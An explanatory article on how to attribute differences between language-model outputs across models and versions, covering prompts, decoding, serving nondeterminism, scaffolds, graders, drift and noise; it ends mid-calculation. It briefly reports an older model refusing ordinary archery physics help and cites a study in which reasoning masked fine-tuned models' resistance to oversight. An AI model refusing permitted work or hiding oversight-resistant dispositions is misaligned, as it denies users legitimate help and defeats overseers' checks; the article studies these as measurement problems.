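# Attributing differences between AI model outputs, across models and across versions of one model

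## What can make two outputs differ

Two large language models, or two releases of one model, often answer the same request differently. Attributing the difference means finding out what caused it. The model itself is the obvious candidate, since developers change it through training, but many other parts of the system also affect the text the user sees, and any of them may have changed too. Attribution matters to developers deciding whether a release is ready, companies choosing between services, and users who suspect that a service has got worse.

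A small case shows how hard it can be to attribute a difference. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced a March 2026 update to the most-used model in ChatGPT, includes several questions, each with one answer from the new version and one from its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant. One question asks for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant offered help with the physics but declined to give guidance for hitting a real target at long range, then listed safer kinds of help and gave some formulas. GPT-5.3 Instant asked for the draw weight, the arrow's mass, the distance and the wind, and calculated as an example that an arrow leaving at 300 feet per second could fly about 845 metres without air resistance. Both answers contain the same textbook formula for range.

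OpenAI credits the new version with better judgment about when to refuse. That may well be right, but the printed pair is compatible with several explanations:

- Training changed how the model responds to questions that touch on weapons.
- GPT-5.2 Instant gives the warning only some of the time, and this was one of those times.
- The two versions ran under different hidden instructions or different settings.
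- ChatGPT supplied one of them with extra information, such as search results or stored facts about the user.
- OpenAI picked a pair with an unusually sharp contrast.

Other pairs in the announcement show that less obvious explanations are plausible. Asked about the biggest baseball signing of the 2025–26 offseason, the old version named Juan Soto's contract, which belonged to the previous offseason, and the new version named Kyle Tucker's. OpenAI offers this pair as an example of better answers from web search, so the difference could come from the search results as well as from how the model used them. In a pair about dating in San Francisco, GPT-5.3 Instant wrote "You're actually moving to New York soon", although the printed question mentions no move. Either ChatGPT had given the model stored facts about the user, in which case the line reflects the product rather than the model, or the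 model made the move up.

### How a system produces an output

Start with the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, the weights determine a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until the answer is complete. *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025) gives the step in symbols:

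wᵢ ~ P_θ( · | w₍<i₎ )

Here θ stands for the weights, w₍<i₎ for the tokens so far, and "~" for "is a draw from". An early draw can affect every token after it. For example, once an answer contains the words "but I can't help with", the most likely continuations are an explanation and an alternative. A version, or snapshot, is one fixed set of weights that a developer releases under a name or date.

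The tokens so far usually include a system prompt, which the application's operator puts before the user's question (the user prompt). The system prompt contains standing instructions on tone, rules and tools, and the user does not normally see it. One line about weapons in the system prompt could produce the whole archery contrast with no change in the weights.

Decoding settings affect how the software picks each token. The main one is temperature, T, which controls how random the choice is. The software in effect raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the weights give two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.69 and 0.31, and at T = 0 the software always picks the more likely token. Many recent models also have a setting for reasoning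 effort, which controls how much intermediate text the model writes before its answer.

Outputs can also differ because of serving, the hardware and software that run the weights. A provider may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money (quantisation) or limit how much text the model can take in. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It adds that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because providers process requests in batches. The make-up of a batch can alter the rounding in the arithmetic, and even a tiny change can determine which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Users reach the model through an endpoint, a network address, and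 the provider can change what runs behind it.

A scaffold is software that gives a model instructions and tools and runs it in a loop, so that it can act as an agent that searches, reads the results, edits a file and tries again. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

The grader, which comes last, is the rule, program, model or person that turns an output into a score. It cannot alter the text, but it can create a difference in the reported results. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got a better result for the customer, but the test as written counted this as a failure.

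Leaving the grader aside, one line holds the whole arrangement:

output ~ P(output | weights, prompt, settings, system)

The bar means "given". "Prompt" covers the system prompt and the user prompt, "settings" means the decoding settings, and "system" covers the serving setup and any scaffold. An output is one draw from this distribution, and changing anything to the right of the bar can change the distribution.

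A single output reveals very little about the distribution it came from. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled many short biographies of an invented historical figure, and most of the characters were called Elara. A reader with only one biography could not have noticed this pattern. They also interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models, one of whom complained that "a single output from model A could have also come from model B".

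Two outputs can differ by chance even when the same model wrote both. Suppose, hypothetically, that GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant were the same model, and that it opened archery answers with a warning half the time. If one answer were sampled under each name, the chance that the "old" one had a warning and the "new" one didn't would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Someone who tried ten such questions would have a 94% chance of finding at least one such pair, and could print only that one.

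### Capability and behaviour

A model's capability is what it can do under some prompt, while its behaviour is what it does under the prompt it receives. Both archery answers contain the range formula, so they show a difference in behaviour but give no reason to think either version is more capable at physics.

The distinction between capability and behaviour has a basis in how developers build chatbots. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* explains that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, a long and expensive first stage. Fine-tuning, a cheaper stage that developers repeat often, shapes behaviour and can bring out or suppress a capability. If so, behaviour should change between updates while capability mostly stays the same. The essay was a reply to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which reported a drop in GPT-4's accuracy on prime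 numbers. The essay attributed that drop to a change in how the model guessed. The division was probably neater in 2023 than it is now, because developers now also use the later stages of training to build skills.

A lower score directly shows only that a model did worse under the test's prompts and settings. To argue that the model has lost an ability, an evaluator has to try to bring it out through clearer instructions, more reasoning or better tools, a process called capability elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about capability is really a claim about a testing configuration unless it describes the elicitation. It cites work by the evaluation group METR on certain agent tasks, where changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. A success that luck cannot explain shows that the model has the ability, but failure under twenty prompts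 doesn't rule it out, because another prompt might have worked.

Models with different weights can also behave the same. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with openly published weights, on medical advice. The share of subtly harmful advice ranged from none to all. He then tested the copies for self-interested choices, resistance to oversight and compliance with harmful requests. When the copies reasoned before answering, those trained on up to three-quarters harmful advice behaved like the copy trained only on correct advice, and behaviour changed only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same copies' behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, which showed that reasoning had hidden the effects of changes in their weights. Kaplan induced these changes deliberately and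 in small models, so it is unknown how often the effects of ordinary updates are hidden in this way.

### Four claims of rising strength

People who say that two models "differ" may mean any of four things:

1. These two outputs differ.
2. The two distributions of outputs differ, by more than chance would produce.
3. The difference lies in a particular layer, such as the weights or the system prompt.
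4. A particular decision in training caused it.

Reading the archery answers shows that the outputs differ, but establishing that the distributions differ requires many answers from each version and a measure of how much two batches from the same version would differ. Kaplan calls this a null test, in which comparing two samples from the same model should give a difference of zero. He gives the example of a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers roughly doubles, from 0.4% to 0.9%. In a thousand answers each, that is four cases against nine, and counts that small easily vary by two or three between runs.

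Suppose a thousand answers from each version did show GPT-5.2 Instant giving the warning far more often. That result would hold for GPT-5.2 Instant as ChatGPT served it. Repetition averages out chance, but it doesn't remove a confound, a factor that differs along with the one under study. If the old version ran under a more cautious system prompt, that prompt was present for all thousand of its answers. Locating the difference requires changing one layer while keeping the others fixed, for example by running both versions under identical instructions and settings.

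Sometimes a single layer can't explain a difference between outputs, because the layers interact. In Kaplan's experiment, the gap between copies depended on both the reasoning setting and the weights. OpenAI's figures show a somewhat similar pattern, with the size of a new version's improvement depending on whether it can search the web. OpenAI reports that, on questions in fields such as medicine and law, GPT-5.3 Instant reduced hallucinations (confident false statements) relative to earlier models by 26.8% with web access and 19.7% without it.

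Even strong proof that the weights are responsible doesn't show what in training caused the difference. A developer may change many things between releases. Fewer refusals among the training examples, a reward for directness, or a penalty on long preambles could each reduce the warnings. OpenAI wrote that the update reflects user feedback about unnecessary refusals, which explains the aim but not the training step that achieved it. The most direct evidence comes from training two copies of a model that differ in only one decision, as Kaplan did with the share of harmful advice. Outsiders cannot do that with a commercial model, and they seldom see the training records.

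How strong a claim someone needs depends on their purpose. A company choosing between two services can stop once it knows that their output distributions differ as served, provided it will use the services in that same form. Someone who wants to fix a fault, or predict whether it will return in the next release, needs a stronger claim.

### What changes when the comparison runs over time

Comparing a model with its own earlier version is harder than comparing two current models, because the earlier version may be gone when an evaluator wants to rerun a doubtful test. OpenAI, for example, kept GPT-5.2 Instant available to paying ChatGPT users for three months and set its retirement for June 3, 2026. Once a version is withdrawn, outsiders have only the answers that someone saved, produced under whatever settings applied at the time.

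A model's name can stay the same when the model or the product around it changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that on May 28, 2026, the company changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant's answers without renaming the model. The same update removed canvas, an editing feature, from that model. Someone comparing saved answers from April and June would therefore be comparing different versions of both the model and the product.

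The test can also change. Evaluators retire questions that have become too easy or have leaked into training data, and an average on the new questions is weak evidence of performance on the old ones. The grader can change too, particularly when it is a language model. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three AI judges score the same research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals one identical score, and replacing version 3.1 with it changed 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%. A Qwen judge became more lenient from one version to the next. A Gemma judge looked stricter on specially constructed proposals, but not clearly so on the wider pool. So there is no standard correction for a newer judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labeled items and having the judge rescore them regularly. Because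 the items and labels stay the same, a shift in the scores means the judge has changed.

People's standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, call a tie or reject both as bad. They used only votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed, which left 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. However, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in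 2024.

The vote records contain no prompt text, so the three researchers could control for harder questions only through labels for language, subject and difficulty. Some of the rise may come from difficulty that those labels miss, but that hidden difficulty would have to be large to explain all of it, because the rise also appears on easy English prompts. Users have complained that ChatGPT and Claude have declined, and such complaints are absolute verdicts of the kind that drifted here. A blind side-by-side choice between the old and new versions is better evidence, if anyone can still run the old one.

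## Choosing the comparison and what to hold fixed

Anyone comparing two models has to choose between running both under identical conditions, which isolates the effect of changing the model, and running each in the setup that suits it best. The second option is closer to measuring capability, because it shows how well each model does once someone has worked out how to use it.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to score all outputs the same way whatever their goal, but to choose how strictly to match prompts and settings based on that goal. A company that wants to swap a new model into an existing product should keep the product's prompts and tools unchanged. A regulator asking how dangerous a model could be should tune the setup for each model.

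Identical conditions take fewer resources and are easier for others to repeat, and nobody can accuse the evaluator of trying harder with one model. When setups are tuned for each model, the evaluator's effort becomes a confound. If someone spends a week on prompts for model A and an afternoon on prompts for model B, A's lead may come from the extra work. One remedy is to give every model the same amount of tuning effort, and to tune on questions that won't count towards the final score. The Network also asks evaluators to document what they changed in each round of tuning, why they changed it, and how the results moved.

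### Why identical settings can favour one model

If someone wrote the shared prompt while working with model A, it probably suits A. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compared 58 prompts across six models on a scoring task. For almost all pairs of models, a prompt's success with one was only weakly related to its success with the other. Model choice still usually mattered more than prompt choice, so a shared prompt is more likely to distort a narrow lead than a wide one.

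A shared format rule can also lower one model's score more than another's. The research group Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, and gives no points unless the answer appears in the form "Answer: {LETTER}". Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the rule hid how well it could answer the science questions.

It also isn't always obvious what "identical" means. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) set five models to a temperature of 0.3, while noting that some models may be more sensitive to temperature than others. Epoch AI instead leaves each model at its provider's default temperature and gives them all an empty system prompt. Either choice is defensible if the evaluator reports it.

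Averaging over several prompts makes the result depend less on any one of them. *Measured or Real?* (2026) put every question to every model in 16 forms, combining four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options. It argues that even then, researchers must report the prompt setting with any ranking of models.

### Splitting a difference between model and scaffold

Suppose an evaluator runs two models in two scaffolds and gets these scores:

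| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 62 |
| Model B | 55 | 70 |

Under identical conditions, model A leads by 5 points in scaffold X, and model B leads by 8 in scaffold Y. With each model in its better scaffold, B leads 70 to 62.

Suppose a company moves from model A in scaffold X to model B in scaffold Y, gains 10 points, and wants to know how much of the gain came from the model. If it changes the model first, the score falls from 60 to 55, and the new scaffold then raises it to 70. This attributes −5 points to the model and +15 to the scaffold. If it changes the scaffold first, the score rises from 60 to 62, and the new model then raises it to 70. This attributes +2 points to the scaffold and +8 to the model. The contribution attributed to the model therefore depends on which change is made first.

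The order matters because the two factors interact. Scaffold Y adds 15 points for B and only 2 for A, and the difference of 13 points appears only when B and Y are together:

10 = −5 (model alone) + 2 (scaffold alone) + 13 (interaction)

The contribution of whichever factor changes last includes the 13-point interaction. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Here the model's share is (−5 + 8)/2 = 1.5 points and the scaffold's is (15 + 2)/2 = 8.5. Splitting the interaction equally gives the same shares, since −5 + 6.5 = 1.5 and 2 + 6.5 = 8.5.

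Climate scientists meet the same problem when they change several conditions in a simulation at once. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) separates decomposition, which finds all the interaction terms, from attribution, which assigns one number to each factor. In the example, the four scores determine the decomposition once the company has chosen A in X as its starting point. Attribution also needs a rule for dividing the 13 points. No single split is the true one, because any such rule, including an equal split, is a convention that the scores can neither support nor refute.

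The average gain of 1.5 points also doesn't predict what happens in either scaffold. Replacing A with B lowers the score by 5 points in X and raises it by 8 in Y. A company that has already chosen a scaffold should look at the difference between the models in that scaffold. Shapley values are more useful for summarising many factors, though exact values for n on/off factors require 2ⁿ runs. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) could calculate exact values for five scaffold components because it tested all 32 combinations.

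In *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, the ranking of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, reversed when the prompting method changed. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Gemini Ultra 83.7%. With a method that samples 32 step-by-step answers, GPT-4 scored 87.3% and Gemini Ultra 90.0%. Google took GPT-4's five-example score from published results, so the reversal could partly reflect differences between evaluators.

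### Crossed designs

A crossed design runs every model in every scaffold, as in the example. Without it, the evaluator might have only a score of 60 for model A in scaffold X and a score of 70 for model B in scaffold Y. Switching models might have added 10 points and switching scaffolds nothing, or switching models might have lost 5 points and switching scaffolds added 15. Any other pair of effects that adds up to 10 would also fit. Adding questions would make both scores more precise, but it wouldn't show how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

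Public leaderboards often have this gap. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and found that 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. A statistical model fitted to all the runs attributed 38% of the variation in ability to scaffolds, but Bulut warns that for most runs the division between model and scaffold came mainly from the statistical model's assumptions. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped, the estimate was 14%, with an uncertainty interval from 2% to 39%.

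A leaderboard can therefore rank complete systems well and the models inside them badly. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how reliable each kind of ranking was on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed model–scaffold pairs scored between 0.94 and 0.99, depending on the benchmark, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. For a single benchmark, the highest reliability that a model ranking can reach, even with unlimited tasks, is

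σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / n)

Here σ²_M is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, σ²_MA is the variance from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal and there are two scaffolds, the ceiling is two-thirds. In the leaderboard data that Hardy and colleagues studied, adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliability of model rankings by less than 0.1.

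Running every model in every scaffold is expensive, so some evaluators run each new model in one fixed reference scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, that scaffold is Terminus 2. Bulut estimated the abilities of 25 models using only their runs in other scaffolds, and the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the models' results in Terminus 2. The choice of reference scaffold seems to have mattered little on this benchmark.

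Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Coding Agents Have Converged* that, on SWE-bench Verified, a scaffold from the company EPAM beat another, Agentless, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to it with GPT-4o. Subtracting a fixed amount for each scaffold therefore can't recover a ranking of the models. Both leaderboards also consist largely of entries from teams that chose and tuned their own combinations, so the teams' skill and effort vary along with the scaffold. A planned experiment avoids that problem. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the same two scaffolds across eight scientific domains.

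Features of the prompt also need to be varied independently. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) gives the example of a cultural comparison in which the language of the prompt changes along with the cultural identity, so their effects can't be separated.

### Comparing versions over time

A comparison over time should use pinned versions, which have dated names such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 that the provider promises not to move to new weights. An undated name, or alias, can point to a different version next month. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026), a study of clinical models, used aliases for its hosted models, and nobody can now tell which versions answered. Even with a pinned version, a provider can still change a hidden prompt or an output limit. Chen and colleagues looked for such changes in their Chatbot Arena data by tracking the length of each fixed model's answers.

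If an evaluator runs the old version on Monday and the new one on Friday, anything else that changed during the week is a confound. Running the two versions side by side removes much of this problem. Software engineers do the same when they time programs, because a computer's speed varies with its temperature and workload. In *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking*, Melis (2026) argues for measuring differences within one experiment rather than comparing absolute figures from separate experiments, because disturbances that affect both programs equally cancel out of the difference.

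*Increasing Efficiency and Result Reliability of Continuous Benchmarking for FaaS Applications* (2024) describes one such design for cloud software. Each round runs both versions in a newly randomized order. If the order were fixed, the version called second might always benefit from something the first call left behind, such as a cached prompt. *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (2026) applied a similar idea to language models, shuffling the 400 calls to each model over two days. Shuffling within each model protects comparisons between the paper's test conditions, but protecting a comparison between versions requires shuffling their calls together.

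Interleaving is impossible when the measurements are months apart. A frozen reference model, which the evaluator tests on both occasions, can then reveal drift in the test itself. Suppose these are the scores:

| | Spring | Autumn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under study | 70 (old version) | 67 (new version) | −3 |
| Frozen reference | 64 | 58 | −6 |

The reference has not changed, so its 6-point fall points to harder questions or a harsher grader. Subtracting that fall from the fall in the model under study gives the difference-in-differences:

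(67 − 70) − (58 − 64) = −3 + 6 = +3

The apparent 3-point decline was probably a 3-point improvement. The calculation assumes that the test became harder by the same amount for both models. This assumption can fail if, for example, the new grader gives long answers lower scores and only one of the models writes them. Using several different reference models helps reveal the problem, because their scores should all change by about the same amount if the assumption holds.

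Chen and colleagues tested the assumption on real votes. For each frequently judged model whose version stayed fixed, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include the model, then subtracted it from the votes on pairs that did. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month, so most of the drift was shared across models. The human-labeled items proposed in *Who Drifted* detect only changes in the judge, whereas rerunning a frozen model also detects changes in the questions and the testing software.

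### When the old version is gone

After a provider withdraws the old version, the evaluator can still run the new one on the old prompts, under the old settings, and have one grader score both the saved answers and the new ones. People can also compare the two sets blind. This removes differences due to a changed grader or changed human standards.

Saved outputs don't let an evaluator see, though, how the old version would have answered a new question or a clearer prompt. If the evaluator saved only one answer per question, those answers show little about how much the old version's answers varied. Saved outputs are also a poor substitute for running the old version in conversations and agent tasks, where each step depends on the one before. For example, a user's saved second message may make no sense after the new model's first reply.

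After the original access to a model ends, another company may still offer it under the same name but run it differently. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) lost its original access to six models while the study was under way. It compared results only within each serving setup, and did not treat differences between a substitute's results and the original ones as a change in the model.

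Before the old version is retired, an evaluator can run it several times on each question, alongside a frozen reference model with downloadable weights. The evaluator can then compare later versions with the old one through the reference, using the subtraction above.

### The record to keep

A later reader can rule out a rival explanation only if the evaluator recorded the relevant detail:

| Item | What to keep |
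|---|---|
| Version | The exact model name in the request, and any identifier in the reply |
| Date | The time of every call |
| Provider | The company and endpoint that served the model |
| Prompts | The full text, including the system prompt and any examples |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and output limit, including defaults |
| Tools | The scaffold's version, the available tools and any web access |
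| Resource limits | Time, tokens, money and number of attempts |
| Grader | Its version, instructions and treatment of unreadable answers |
| Raw outputs | Every answer before scoring, including refusals and failed calls |

Gaps in such records can make differences hard to explain. Epoch AI measured 55% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a claimed score of 65%. It suspects different settings but couldn't identify the cause, because testers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures. Liu and colleagues found a single usable model name in only 61 of 134 SWE-bench Verified entries. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that the same model family can differ in context capacity and speed between providers and over time, so the provider and date belong in the record too.

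Raw results also let others catch mistakes. Bulut found that one Gemini 3 Pro run had a reported score of 69.6%, but its task file marked every task as a failure. Leaving that run and one other faulty run in the data would have made the estimated variation due to particular model–scaffold pairs more than five times as large.

### Fixing the analysis beforehand

Model outputs cost little to generate, so an evaluator can easily try many prompts, temperatures and scoring rules. Lin warns against running dozens of such variations and reporting only the one that gave a significant result. If two models are equal and an evaluator runs twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%.

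Before collecting data, the evaluator should write down the expected difference, the models and setups, the questions, the number of answers, the main measure and the rules for excluding data. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of successive generations of open chat models, named one main comparison and labelled the others exploratory. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) also fixed the number of requests in advance, at 320, so no one could keep collecting answers until the result looked right.

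An evaluator who tunes the prompt for each model needs some freedom to experiment, because nobody knows in advance which prompt will suit a model. The evaluator can still fix the tuning budget and the rule for choosing the final prompt before starting. An unexpected difference is worth investigating, but it needs to be tested again on new questions.

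## Measuring how much a model differs from itself

Kaplan ran his null test on 40 setups of two small models to see how large a gap chance alone can produce. He asked each setup the same questions about self-interest twice, and the share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two samples. A 3-point gap between two models on the same questions would therefore be very weak evidence of a real difference between them.

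### Random choice of tokens

For every possible next token i, a model calculates a score zᵢ, called a logit. The sampling software turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%, and at T = 2 they are about 51%, 31% and 19%. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so the software has to treat that setting as a special case.

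Small chances of picking a less likely token add up over a long answer. If the most likely token has a 99% chance at every step, the chance that a 200-token answer contains only the most likely tokens is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

The draws come from a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, or seed. Some services let users set the seed, but as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, this fixes only the random numbers. The probabilities can still vary slightly from one request to the next, which also affects answers at temperature zero.

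### Why answers vary at temperature zero

The cause is rounding. A chip stores each number with a limited number of digits, so it rounds after each addition. Suppose it kept three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A logit is the result of a huge number of additions, so their order affects its last digits, which can decide between two nearly tied tokens.

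It is less obvious why the order changes between identical requests. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that for language models this is mostly not because a chip's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought. The company repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got exactly the same result every time.

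The number of requests that the server processes together varies. When many requests arrive at once, each core can compute one request's sum from start to finish. When few arrive, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits a long sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. An identical batch would give an identical result, but users can't control who else is using the service.

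To see how much this matters, the Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model generated 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, in a sentence about Feynman's birth, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Later near-ties between candidate tokens split the 992 further. The Lab then replaced the relevant routines with ones that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

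The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, built on this fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of 50 trials each on a smaller Qwen model. The model produced up to 18 distinct outputs per test in the ordinary mode and only one in the repeatable mode. The repeatable mode was about a third slower on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) notes that test suites and AI judges still commonly rely on the assumption that temperature zero gives repeatable output.

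A single different token can change the rest of an agent's attempt at a task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst scores from ten runs with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration, and the spread was no smaller at temperature zero. In one pair of temperature-zero attempts, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "search for" a piece of code in one attempt and "check" the source code in the other. The first attempt looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

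*WatchPoint* (2026) incidentally provides a similar measurement. It compared a coding model working alone with the same model helped by a simulated user. Because the user stepped in only after a failed first attempt, the first attempts were two runs of the same setup at temperature zero. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. Rounding may not explain all of these changes, because an agent's tools can also respond differently or take longer on a second run.

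### A repeatable answer is still one answer

With SGLang's repeatable mode, or a fixed seed and a server that behaves the same way each time, an evaluator can reproduce the same answer any number of times. This is useful for finding a software fault, but all the copies together are still only one draw from the model's output distribution.

Sampling at temperature zero can exaggerate or hide a change between versions. Suppose the old version gives "Queens" a probability of 51% and "New York City" 49%, and the new version reverses the two numbers. Every answer at temperature zero changes, although each probability has shifted by only two percentage points. Now suppose "Queens" falls from 99% to 51% and "New York City" rises from 1% to 49%. The answer at temperature zero stays the same, but a user at temperature 1 would now see "New York City" about half the time.

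Temperature can also change how well a model performs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, in one scaffold, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero. Devstral-2 did about equally well at 0.2 and at zero. An evaluator who uses temperature zero to get less variable results may therefore measure behaviour that users never see.

If a test needs only a one-token answer and the provider reveals token probabilities, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the probability of the correct token as the score, which makes sampling unnecessary. For longer answers, the evaluator has to sample repeatedly at the temperature users will get.

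### Prediction noise and data noise

Prediction noise is variation from drawing different answers to the same question, while data noise is variation from the choice of test questions. For example, two models could both average 50%. The first always answers the same half of the questions correctly and the rest incorrectly, so its score on a given test never changes, but a new test might contain more of the questions it can answer. The second has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, so its score varies between runs of the same test.

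The law of total variance separates the two. Write A for a model's score on one answer, and x for a question drawn at random:

Var(A) = Varₓ(E[A | x]) + Eₓ(Var[A | x])

E means an average and Var a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The first term on the right is the data variance, which measures how much the model's success rate differs between questions. The second is the prediction variance, which measures how much its answers to one question vary in quality. The total is 0.25 for both imaginary models, but it is all data variance for the first and all prediction variance for the second. Real models fall in between. If a model's success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the data variance would be 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6, which also add up to 0.25.

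*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a group of models that averaged about 83% on two tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their success varied more from one table question to another.

Data noise matters when the evaluator wants to draw conclusions beyond the test questions. A company that cares only about its 200 standard requests can ignore it. Anyone making a claim about coding or medicine in general has to include it, because the test is only a sample of possible questions. NIST calls accuracy on the test questions benchmark accuracy and accuracy across all possible questions generalized accuracy, and found pairs of models that differed significantly on the first but not on the second.

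The decomposition also explains why Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. On true-or-false questions at temperature zero, the model with evenly spread success rates always gives its more likely answer, so each success rate above one half becomes 1 and each one below becomes 0. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeating questions can average away prediction variance, but not the data variance that replaced it.

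### Which noise is larger when two models take the same test

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of scored answers. The data included about 1,000 answers to each question in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Wang used paired comparisons, subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question before calculating the noise.

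Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in these comparisons. On MATH500, the data part of the standard error (the typical distance between a measured average and its true value) was typically less than half the prediction part. The data part was about one-sixth of the prediction part for two models that Wang's colleagues trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified.

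Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels much of the data noise. Models with similar training tend to do badly on the same questions, so an unusually hard test lowers both scores and has little effect on the gap. Prediction noise does not cancel. Each model's answers are drawn independently, so the two prediction variances add.

Pairing and repetition therefore work well together. Wang gives these approximate figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that each solve about half:

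| Method | Smallest gap that counts as significant |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 2–4 points |

The finding has exceptions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at temperature 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same. All of Wang's data come from tests that score answers for correctness, so the balance between the two could be different for tone, refusals or length.

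### One gap, two standard errors

Suppose model A answers 78% of 500 questions correctly and model B answers 75%, with one answer per question. If each model had taken its own separate test, the standard error of the 3-point gap would combine the errors of the two scores:

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 500 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ 0.027

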